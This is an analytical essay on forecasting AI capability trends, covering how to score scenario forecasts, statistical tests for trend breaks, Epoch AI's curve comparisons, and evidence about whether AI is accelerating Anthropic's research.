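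Mathematics later produced a bigger surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%. These misses show that people underestimated AI at mathematics, but not whether its progress was smooth or sudden. There was some warning, since scores on FrontierMath had risen from 40% to 94% in the nine months before the announcement.

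### Scenarios that can't fail

Many scenarios are hard to score because, unlike the Olympiad bet, they don't set precise terms. Lunt predicts that at the end of 2027 AI will still not make important scientific breakthroughs, "except by accident". The Millennium Prize solution looks like a clear counterexample, but Lunt could call it an accident or say that it didn't need deep thinking. "Nothing particularly scary happens" is even harder to check. His prediction that AI models will still reason in text, rather than in an internal code that people can't read, should be fairly easy to score.

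Forecasts of takeoff leave similar room for generous grading. In the May 2027 part of *AI 2027*, AI companies sideline or fire individual "AI safety sympathizers". The forecasting company FutureSearch, looking back at the scenario, compares this with the US government's order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's AI. It acknowledges that the government acted against a whole company, but argues that the political logic was similar. A grader who accepts matches this loose will find one for almost any political scenario. The AI Futures Project's own grading includes a passage about how developers train models. The passage was already true when *AI 2027* came out, and the team calls it an easy prediction.

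Vagueness matters less for technical claims, which usually come with a number. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) checked each claim in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote before he co-wrote *AI 2027*. The technical forecasts held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. A single grade for the whole scenario would have hidden this difference.

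### One branch or the whole distribution

A scenario mixture is a probability distribution, so its score should depend on the probability that the whole mixture gave to the outcome. A regime with 10% weight should fail to happen nine times out of ten, so one such failure is almost no evidence about the quality of the mixture.

*AI 2027* follows a single scenario. Todd calls it a modal forecast, meaning it describes the most likely path rather than the middle of the range, and titotal notes that 2027 was no author's median. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave a probability distribution for when the Automated Coder would arrive. They define it as an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

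| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

If this AI arrives in 2035, Kokotajlo's forecast will look poor, while the date will be well inside the ranges of the other two. But Lifland's very wide range, which spreads probability over the decades to 2070, leaves less for the years around 2030. If the AI arrives around then, he will score lower than a forecaster who favoured those years.

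Judging the distribution can also make the authors look worse than judging the branch does. Less than three months before the November update, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. If the 1.7 is right, the story was only five months too slow, but the model behind their forecasts scores below $\log_2 0.04$, or worse than −4.6 bits, compared with −1 for someone who had said 50%.

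### The two records side by side

The table compares forecasts that extended a line with forecasts that added a bend. All but the last are for the horizon at 50% success in November 2026, with 40 hours as the outcome. The last is for the horizon at 80% success at the end of the year, with Todd's six hours as the outcome.

| Forecast | Data up to | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month line | February 2025 | 2.3 doublings too low |
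| Four-month line | February 2025 | 0.1 doublings too low |
| Wharton S-curve | November 2025 | At least 3 doublings too low |
| Path at the speed of *AI 2027* | Spring 2025 | About 4 doublings too high |

On this measure both straight lines did better than both bends. The S-curve did worst relative to how far ahead it forecast, since it had nine months more data than the lines. But this is one outcome on one measure, and neither bend was its authors' central forecast. *AI 2027* did much better on revenue, and perhaps on the acceleration of research, which a trend in time horizons doesn't predict.

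The four-month line is also a less pure example of single-trend extrapolation than it seems, because a forecaster choosing it in early 2025 had to ignore five years of data and believe that progress had recently changed speed. Todd found this hard to judge at the time, and many of his forecasts were about halfway between the old rate and the new one.

Giving each rate its own branch would have been a reasonable response to that doubt. Suppose a forecaster weighted the two lines equally and gave each a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one doubling. For an outcome of 40 hours, that mixture scores 0.9 bits less than the four-month line alone and 3 bits more than the seven-month line alone. A forecaster more than about 77% sure of the faster rate would have expected to score better, on these two outcomes, by dropping the slower one.

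## Test whether the trend has already broken

The weight METR's faster line deserved in early 2025 depended on whether the trend had really changed in 2024. People can't settle that by looking at a chart alone, because they readily see bends in random scatter. A break test compares two explanations of the same data, one with a single rate and one in which the rate changes.

### Why a broken line always fits better

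The simplest rival to a straight line is a pair of segments that meet at a break date $\tau$:

$$y=a+bt\qquad\text{or}\qquad y=a+bt+c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau).$$

The broken line always fits past data at least as well as the straight one, because the two are identical when $c=0$ and least squares gives another value only when that reduces the errors. A small bend almost always reduces them, even in data with no break. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the fit improved by more than chance would produce.

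The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a charge for each parameter:

$$\mathrm{BIC}=n\log\frac{\mathrm{SSR}}{n}+p\log n,$$

where $n$ is the number of data points, SSR is the sum of squared errors and $p$ is the number of fitted parameters. The model with the lower BIC wins. The older Akaike criterion (AIC) charges 2 per parameter instead of $\log n$, as *Determination of a structural break in a mean-reverting process* (2016) explains, so it is more lenient whenever there are more than seven data points.

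Epoch AI applied both criteria to the ECI, using 17 record-setting scores from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible break dates and kept the one that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024.

| Model | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two joined segments | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

These figures imply that including the break cuts the squared errors by about 42%, which lowers the BIC by 9.1. The two extra parameters add $2\log 17\approx5.7$, so the net reduction is 3.4. Epoch AI converts this to a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the data are 5.7 times as likely with a break as without one. This is decent evidence but far from proof, since someone who initially thought a break was a quarter as likely as a steady trend would now give it a probability of 59%.

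### Searching for the date

The BIC treats the break date as one ordinary parameter, so its penalty is too small when someone has tried thousands of dates and kept the best. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the false positive rate rises less than it would if they were independent, but it is still above 5%.

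*Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025) describes a modified BIC in which the penalty for a break date is three times the penalty for a coefficient. Under this criterion, the penalty for the ECI's break would be $4\log 17\approx11.3$, more than the 9.1 improvement in fit, so the single line would be preferred. The larger penalty comes from theory about large samples and abrupt changes, so it is only a rough guide for 17 points and two segments that have to meet. Still, a result that depends on the choice of criterion is fragile. Climate researchers have the same difficulty. In *Estimating breakpoints between climate states in the Cenozoic Era* (2024), the BIC selects twelve breaks and a stricter criterion selects six in the same record.

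Econometricians often test for breaks using Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's methods. They test every allowed break date, compare the strongest result with critical values that account for the search, and then look for further breaks one at a time. With James Hamilton's switching model, they instead treat the regime as hidden and estimate the probability of each regime at every date.

For tests of the first kind, Boldea and Hall recommend simulating the critical values. The forecaster fits a single line, multiplies each error by a random number such as $+1$ or $-1$, and adds the errors back to the line to make an artificial history with no break. Running the full search on hundreds of these histories shows how large an improvement chance alone can produce.

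*TasteVal* (2026), which compares how efficiently AI models and human experts choose experiments, shows how searching for the break date affects a forecast. Its measure of the models' efficiency doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and every 3 months afterwards. With the break date held fixed, the interval for the new doubling time is 2.3 to 4.8 months. When the researchers chose the date again in each resampled dataset, the interval widened to 1.7 to 5.0 months. Anyone who extrapolates from the new rate should use the wider interval.

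Lasting shocks can also cause false positives. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026), a paper on electricity demand, proves that if shocks fade slowly enough, the BIC will almost certainly find a break in a long series that has none. A run of good luck then looks like a new regime, because the apparent improvement in fit grows as a power of $n$ while the penalty grows only as $\log n$. AI progress may well have this property, since gains from better training methods persist. The artificial histories should therefore include shocks that carry over from one model to the next. Flipping the sign of each error separately would remove this carryover.

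### Epoch AI's eight curves

Held-out prediction avoids some of these problems, because a curve that has bent to fit noise will usually predict badly. The fullest study of this kind is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It covers four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index, which Epoch AI built from results on individual questions in several benchmarks
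- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | $a+bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant for each type |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two segments if the BIC is lower | Constant after any break |
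| Log-augmented linear | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | Rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | Rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

For the time horizon these formulas describe a logarithm, so the exponential curve there means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

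Epoch AI tested the curves with an expanding window. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. It then added the next observation, refitted and predicted again, repeating this until the data ran out. The main criterion was the root-mean-square error on scores up to six months past the end of the window. Epoch AI chose this horizon in advance, as a compromise between testing real forecasts and having enough data to test them on. It also recorded errors for the next model alone and at three, nine and twelve months.

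It repeated the whole analysis on four versions of the data. One used only models that set a record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values, and one of these interpolated between records so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line from 2023 onward. Fitting reasoning and non-reasoning models separately worked best across the three. In that fit, reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

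On WeirdML V2, a single line did best. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent training has not focused on working with so few attempts and no tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a real break. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, so the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

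I trust the finding of an acceleration more than the ranking of the curves. The reasoning split had the benefit of hindsight, because the first reasoning models came out in September 2024 and nobody choosing candidates that June would have known to separate them from the rest. The errors also overlap heavily, since the same few models from 2025 appear in many of the windows.

### Several curves are still in contention

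Epoch AI tested each top-ranked curve by removing one observation at a time, or a block of 10% in the daily data, and ranking the curves again. It counted any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best. Several accelerating curves qualified on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

Suppose the ECI is rising by 14 points a year today. A line continues at that rate, while three other curves start at the same rate and bend upward equally sharply at first. One of the three, a hyperbola, becomes infinite in ten years. Six months is too short to tell these four curves apart.

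| Curve | Gain after 6 months | After 4 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 7.0 | 56 | 112 |
| Quadratic | 7.4 | 78 | 202 |
| Exponential | 7.4 | 86 | 277 |
| Hyperbola | 7.4 | 93 | 560 |

After six months, all four curves are within half a point of one another, while individual models typically fall more than a point from the trend. The three rising curves also differ by less than a point over the previous two years. Yet after eight years the hyperbola's gain is five times the line's. The April study therefore gives good reason to reject the old, slower line for forecasts of the next year or so. But a forecast for the 2030s depends mostly on whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up, which can't be determined from the study.

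Later data slightly favour a new constant rate over continuous acceleration, at least up to June 2026. In the dataset that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026, the record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Continuous acceleration should have made the second rate noticeably higher. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November favours acceleration, but it is a single score from a newer release of the index.

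### Two descriptions of the same index

Epoch AI has published two accounts of the ECI's acceleration, and their numbers don't match.

| | Joined segments | Lines split by type |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models used | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
| Slower rate | 8.3 points a year | 6.4 points a year |
| Faster rate | 15.5 points a year | 14.2 points a year |
| Start of the faster rate | April 2024 | September 2024 |
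| Jump in level | None allowed | 4.7 points |

Much of the disagreement comes from the jump on 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. On that date, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. Joined segments can't jump, so they cover the gap by rising earlier and more steeply, which moves the estimated break to a date before any reasoning model was public.

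The data differ too, because the joined fit includes the rapid gains of 2022, which raise its slower rate. It also counts only models that set an overall record, whereas the non-reasoning line extends to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, long after reasoning models had taken the lead.

The slower rate in the split version also depends heavily on one model, GPT-4. It scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next record, almost a year later, was only 126.5. If we drop GPT-4 and refit the other nine non-reasoning models, their rate rises from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year. Reasoning models would then be improving 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning models, down from 2.2 times. The jump stays at about five points, so it is better established than the change in slope. However, the longer dataset gives some support for the slower rate without relying on GPT-4. In that dataset, the ECI rose by about 6.3 points a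 year from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

The choice between the two accounts hardly matters for a 2027 forecast, because their faster rates differ by little more than a point a year. It matters more for finding the cause, since an April break would rule out the release of reasoning models as the trigger, but the date is too uncertain to support that conclusion. When Epoch AI resampled the data for the joined fit, the 90% interval for the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Even this interval depends on the assumption that there was no jump.

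*Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (2026) recommends reporting the probability that a break happened within a range of dates if the evidence is spread over neighbouring dates. For the ECI, it is more defensible to claim that the trend broke some time in 2024 than that it broke on 8 April.

The time horizon trend has a smaller and later break. Epoch AI estimated that it came in October 2024 and that growth was 40% faster afterwards, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. Kwa and colleagues' change from a seven-month doubling time to a four-month one is a 75% increase in the growth rate, but their seven-month trend line also covers the recent models. A forecaster who reads that "the trend broke in 2024" should therefore check which two trend lines the writer compared.

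The two breaks don't independently confirm each other, because they may share a measurement artefact, as *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out.

### How soon a new break would show

All these tests concern a break more than a year old. To see how quickly someone could detect a new one, Ho and colleagues ran simulations. In a typical run, they simulated 600 models released over ten years, with capability rising steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, estimated capabilities from the scores alone, and fitted a line with one break to the record-setting models. They counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the new slope to the old passed a set threshold.

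With realistic noise, they detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months if every model accelerated. Noise mattered most. Raising it from half to four times the realistic level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated trend never changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress has recently doubled in speed, and that the method always detects it when it has. After an alarm, the probability is

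$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.90\times0.38}\approx23\%.$$

An alarm after three months is therefore a reason to look more closely, as Ho and colleagues recommend, but not a good reason to replace the trend line.

The method also narrowly missed the break of 2024. On real data, it found that progress sped up in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on the paper's own capability scale. That is a ratio of 1.95, and the threshold was 2. Including models from before 2023 reduced the ratio to about 1.7. Lowering the threshold would catch this break but produce even more false alarms.

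The simulated acceleration also began on a single day, whereas a real one might build up gradually, as Epoch AI acknowledges. A gradual change would probably take longer to detect, because the early scores would lie close to the old trend line. Detection within two or three months is therefore best read as possible under good conditions.

### The order of tests

A forecaster who suspects a break could work through these steps, from the cheapest to the most demanding.

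1. **Check the scale.** Use one release of one measure, and look for flat stretches like the one that Nguyen and Fithian found.
2. **Compare new scores with the old trend's prediction interval.** For 31 December 2026, Epoch AI's 90% interval for a new ECI record runs from 166.2 to 176.3. One score outside it is weak evidence. Several from different companies would be much stronger.
3. **Write down any date suggested by outside events before fitting a break.** Testing one date chosen in advance avoids the penalty for searching. A positive result can still come from a change at some other date, so try the neighbouring dates afterwards.
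4. **If there is no such date, search for one and simulate the search.** Leave several models on each side of every candidate date. Run the same search on artificial histories without a break, including some in which shocks persist, and see how often they produce an equally large improvement.
5. **Fit a level shift, a slope change and both together.** If the fit allows only a slope change, a jump will distort both the date and the new rate.
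6. **Remove one model at a time, then one company at a time.** A slope that changes as much as the non-reasoning rate does without GPT-4 needs a much wider interval.
7. **Test held-out predictions.** The broken line should beat both the single line and a smooth accelerating curve at the distance that the forecast needs, or as near to it as the data allow.
8. **Repeat the test on a measure built from different tasks.** If the break doesn't appear there, as on WeirdML V2, limit the claim to the kind of work that did speed up.

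## Find out why the trend changed and decide whether to add a regime

A break test can show that progress sped up and roughly when, but not why, and how long the faster rate will last depends on the cause. For example, the scores of Anthropic's recent models on the AECI, the company's internal capability index, have lately risen by about 29 points a year, roughly 1.9 times the earlier rate of 15. By the start of December 2026, an internal model had reached 186.3. The table extends this record for a year under four possible causes, with made-up details for how each one plays out.

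| Cause of the faster progress | What happens next | AECI in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| One unusually large training run | The old rate resumes | 201 |
| Catching up on neglected work | The fast rate lasts six more months, then the old rate resumes | 208 |
| A better training method | The fast rate continues | 215 |
| AI that speeds up AI research | The rate doubles over the year | 228 |

A single large training run would cause a level shift, but with so few models, that jump followed by ordinary growth can look like a steeper line. The highest forecast is 27 points above the lowest, nearly a year of progress even at the fast rate.

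### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed attempt yet to find out why a trend broke. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

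*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the evidence METR had, which included scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, measures of pre-training and reinforcement learning, forecasts for a future model, staffing data, employee surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

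*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that since October 2025 Anthropic has improved its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The ratio on the AECI is about 1.9, up from 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

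Lorica reports that the ratio runs from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are handled. If the old rate was 15 points a year, the new one could be from 17 to 44. Adding models from other developers lowers the ratio to 1.4, so Anthropic may have sped up much more than the field as a whole.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the faster rate began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

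The published scores can't confirm this. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed four explanations for the strong results of Mythos Preview, a large Anthropic model that appeared about two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The results might be a fluke, or they might come from an unusually large training run (Mythos cost users about five times as much). AI might also have learned general skills for long tasks, or made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd favoured the first two explanations. Later internal models stayed close to the faster trend, which makes a fluke unlikely and rules out a jump followed by a full return to the old rate.

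A jump followed by a smaller acceleration is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview plus a 1.63-fold increase in slope fits quite well. If the change in slope is delayed by ten weeks, to give researchers time to learn to use the new model, the increase becomes 1.69-fold. Part of METR's 1.9-fold increase could therefore be a one-off gain.

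### Reinforcement learning that arrived late

The writer nostalgebraist explains Anthropic's break without assuming that AI sped up research. OpenAI's rate had doubled in much the same way in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to do much research. nostalgebraist suggests that both breaks may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which Anthropic adopted about a year after OpenAI.

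This reading also explains why the frontier's rate of improvement hasn't doubled twice. OpenAI's models led after 2024. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company's rate doubled, so once its own rate doubled, it caught up and took over the frontier. If nostalgebraist is right, there is no particular reason to expect Anthropic's rate to double again. The new rate could even fall if dprkay is right that reinforcement learning already takes so much of the training compute that its share may be unable to double again.

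METR's finding about compute, at least in its public form, doesn't refute this, because a company can keep its total training compute on trend while moving a larger share of it into reinforcement learning. We would also expect the lower ratio of 1.4 with other developers included if OpenAI had already sped up, since that would raise the earlier rate in the comparison.

One problem with nostalgebraist's explanation is that Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could already reason at length before answering, in February 2025, about eight months before the company's trend broke. The explanation therefore holds only if Anthropic scaled up the training behind this ability well after first using it.

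The two sides partly agree. METR also thinks that factors other than AI played a larger role at the start, and reinforcement learning could be one of them. The two sides disagree about what is keeping progress fast a year later, and that question matters more for a forecast.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's text, and METR could disclose the removals and whether the missing evidence mattered to its findings. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster.

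Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version. METR saw how much compute went to each kind of training, which could show whether reinforcement learning grew sharply in late 2025, but outsiders can't see those figures.

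In the remaining text, Anthropic's own researchers disagree about the cause. According to dprkay, METR quotes 11 of them. Two mention hiring, one of whom calls it the biggest factor. Another favors a factor other than AI, but the text redacts what it is.

Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible in a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Anthropic's stated reason may be sincere, but outside forecasters still can't check the 80%, so they have to treat it as the judgement of informed people.

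### Pre-training loss as a way to separate causes

Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before reinforcement learning begins, so it can help distinguish improvements in pre-training from improvements in reinforcement learning. Companies rarely share their loss curves, but OpenAI and Anthropic both published theirs in November and December 2026.

Loss data show what caused the 2024 break. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which OpenAI released 11 months later. The two models had about the same loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. At the slower rates that Epoch AI fitted to the years before the break, scores would have risen by six to eight points in 11 months. Since pre-training had hardly changed, most of the 22-point gain must have come from work done after it, mainly reinforcement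 learning.

Anthropic's loss curve is some evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning explained the whole change in trend, the loss should have kept falling at its old rate. METR thinks it fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's loss, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). So something else probably improved too, but better hardware or more staff could explain the faster fall as easily as help from AI.

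OpenAI's loss curve has a much sharper break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines 13 OpenAI models tested on the same code. It finds that logarithmic loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times.

AI could have caused this acceleration, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. In about March 2026, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI could then apply the ideas it had accumulated and use computing capacity it already had.

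Some rough arithmetic supports gw. Four years at 0.022 is a total fall of 0.088. If all of it happened in two productive years and none in the two stalled ones, the normal rate is 0.044 a year. Making up two missed years and adding nine months of normal progress gives

$$2\times0.044+0.75\times0.044\approx0.12,$$

and nine months at 0.156 a year also gives about 0.12. Progress surely didn't stop completely for two years, so the close match is partly luck. Still, catching up could account for most of a sevenfold acceleration, and in that case the fast rate would soon end.

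It is also unclear how much this break matters for capability. METR found no matching break in the ECI or in an index of its own. In a note that Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, a skill that improves benchmark results but that the loss doesn't measure. This is a hypothesis, and METR reviewed the note less than its usual reports. For now, someone forecasting the ECI shouldn't use the break in OpenAI's loss trend as a reason to predict a faster rise.

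### Direct evidence of uplift

If AI is causing the acceleration, the people who use it should be getting more done. Controlled trials are the best way to measure this uplift because they compare similar tasks with and without AI. METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, found that AI made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

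A second trial began in August 2025. The following February, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers chose their own tasks, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 developers from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

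Neither result rules out zero uplift, and METR considers both unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to time any one task. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial suggests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes a little further, saying that recent models do speed developers up materially, but the trial can't show by how much.

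Most of the direct evidence from inside Anthropic comes from asking staff how much AI raises their productivity. Todd reports that in February 2026 the median researcher estimated a twofold gain from Claude Opus 4.6. He also reports an average estimate of fourfold for Mythos Preview, while Greenblatt put the true gain at about 1.6-fold. Cotra reports that by the autumn, staff using internal models estimated a gain of about twelvefold. If they still overestimated by the ratio that Todd's and Greenblatt's figures imply, the true gain was about fivefold.

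In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised these surveys for their small sample, question wording and coarse answer choices. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Larger surveys would still need to separate gains in speed from gains in value, which METR (2026) tried to do in a survey published in May. If a researcher uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take, but only two are worth making, speed has risen tenfold and the value of the work has risen much less.

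Cotra points out that the staff's twelvefold estimate roughly matches the labour uplift she infers from METR's doubled rate of progress. To infer that uplift, she assumes that AI caused the doubling, so the match can't confirm that it did.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate uplift from code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose that research output $R$ depends on code $C$ and on other work $N$, such as planning and writing:

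$$R=C^{\alpha}N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of time that researchers used to spend on code. If that was half, and AI doesn't help with anything else, output rises by a factor of $8^{0.5}\approx2.8$.

This figure hardly changes under other assumptions about how well code can replace other work. If code replaces it easily, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, so they need to write only about four times as much code per hour to produce eight times as much overall. If code replaces it poorly, they will spend less time coding and more on other work, so AI must be speeding up coding far more than eightfold.

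The quality of the code matters more. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they used AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83, a value near the middle of that range, lowers the estimated uplift to 2.1. If half of the remaining code has little use, the estimate falls to about 1.5. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

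Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's data are evidence against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as many tokens as in July, and code per contributor rose about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher barely grew. If AI doubles the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should see a similar speedup, since its models are almost as good.

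That objection has some merit, because experiments are closer to research progress than lines of code are. But a shortage of computing power could also hold the number of experiments steady while AI helps researchers choose better ones. Overall, the evidence makes some uplift very likely and a large one plausible, but none of it measures how much of Anthropic's faster AECI growth comes from AI.

### Anthropic's threshold as a definition

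Anthropic's safety policy includes a working definition of a new regime, which it calls "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra summarises its two conditions. First, the company observes or expects progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

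This definition is more useful than one based on rate alone, because its second condition would exclude a doubling that came from a larger budget. "Plausibly" is a low standard of proof, which makes sense for a company deciding when to take precautions. But a forecaster who extends the new regime for years needs better evidence of its cause.

Using an exact factor of two also causes problems. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic put the speed-up below two in its public August risk report. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe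 from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

When the plausible range runs from 1.1 to 2.9, nobody can tell 1.97 from 2.03. Progress also doesn't change in any special way at exactly 2, so the date a company crosses 2 shouldn't be treated as the date of a break in the trend.

A company can also meet the first condition by expecting faster progress. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current ones. This is a forecast by well-informed people, so counting it as another observation of the break would be a mistake.

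### A rule for adding a regime

A forecaster can add a regime because the data already show it or because there are good grounds to expect it. These two cases require different evidence.

**A regime seen in the data** should meet three conditions.

- It predicts held-out points better than the old trend does.
- It appears on several measures or at several developers. Otherwise the cause may be one test or one company's circumstances.
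- It has a measured cause, meaning that someone has compared cases in which the suspected cause differs and little else does. Without one, a forecaster may know the new rate but not how long to extend it.

If a break meets only the first two conditions, the new rate is still the better guide for the next few months. For longer forecasts, the forecaster should allow for several possible causes and project a separate future for each.

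**A regime not yet seen** can't pass a held-out test, so it has to meet other conditions.

- It has a known mechanism that someone can describe step by step.
- It has a measurable trigger, with a number and a deadline that the forecaster sets in advance.
- Its forecast differs from the trend's by more than the measurement error at the date of interest. If it doesn't, the extra regime adds work without changing the answer.

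A prediction that AI will stall because it lacks "deep" thinking has no clear trigger unless it includes a test of deep thinking. A vague story about a sudden breakthrough usually lacks a clear mechanism too.

### The breaks of 2024 and 2025 under the rule

| Condition | Break of 2024 | Anthropic's break of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts held-out points | Yes | Yes, but over a short period |
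| Several measures or developers | Three of Epoch AI's four measures | Two related indices, one developer |
| Measured cause | Reinforcement learning | None in public |

The evidence supports treating the 2024 break as a new regime. The break did well in Epoch AI's held-out tests, though the indices may share a bias towards multi-step reasoning. Comparing GPT-4o with o3 also gives a cause for the break without relying on the shape of a trend line. A forecast made today should start from the faster rate and give little weight to a return to the 2023 rate.

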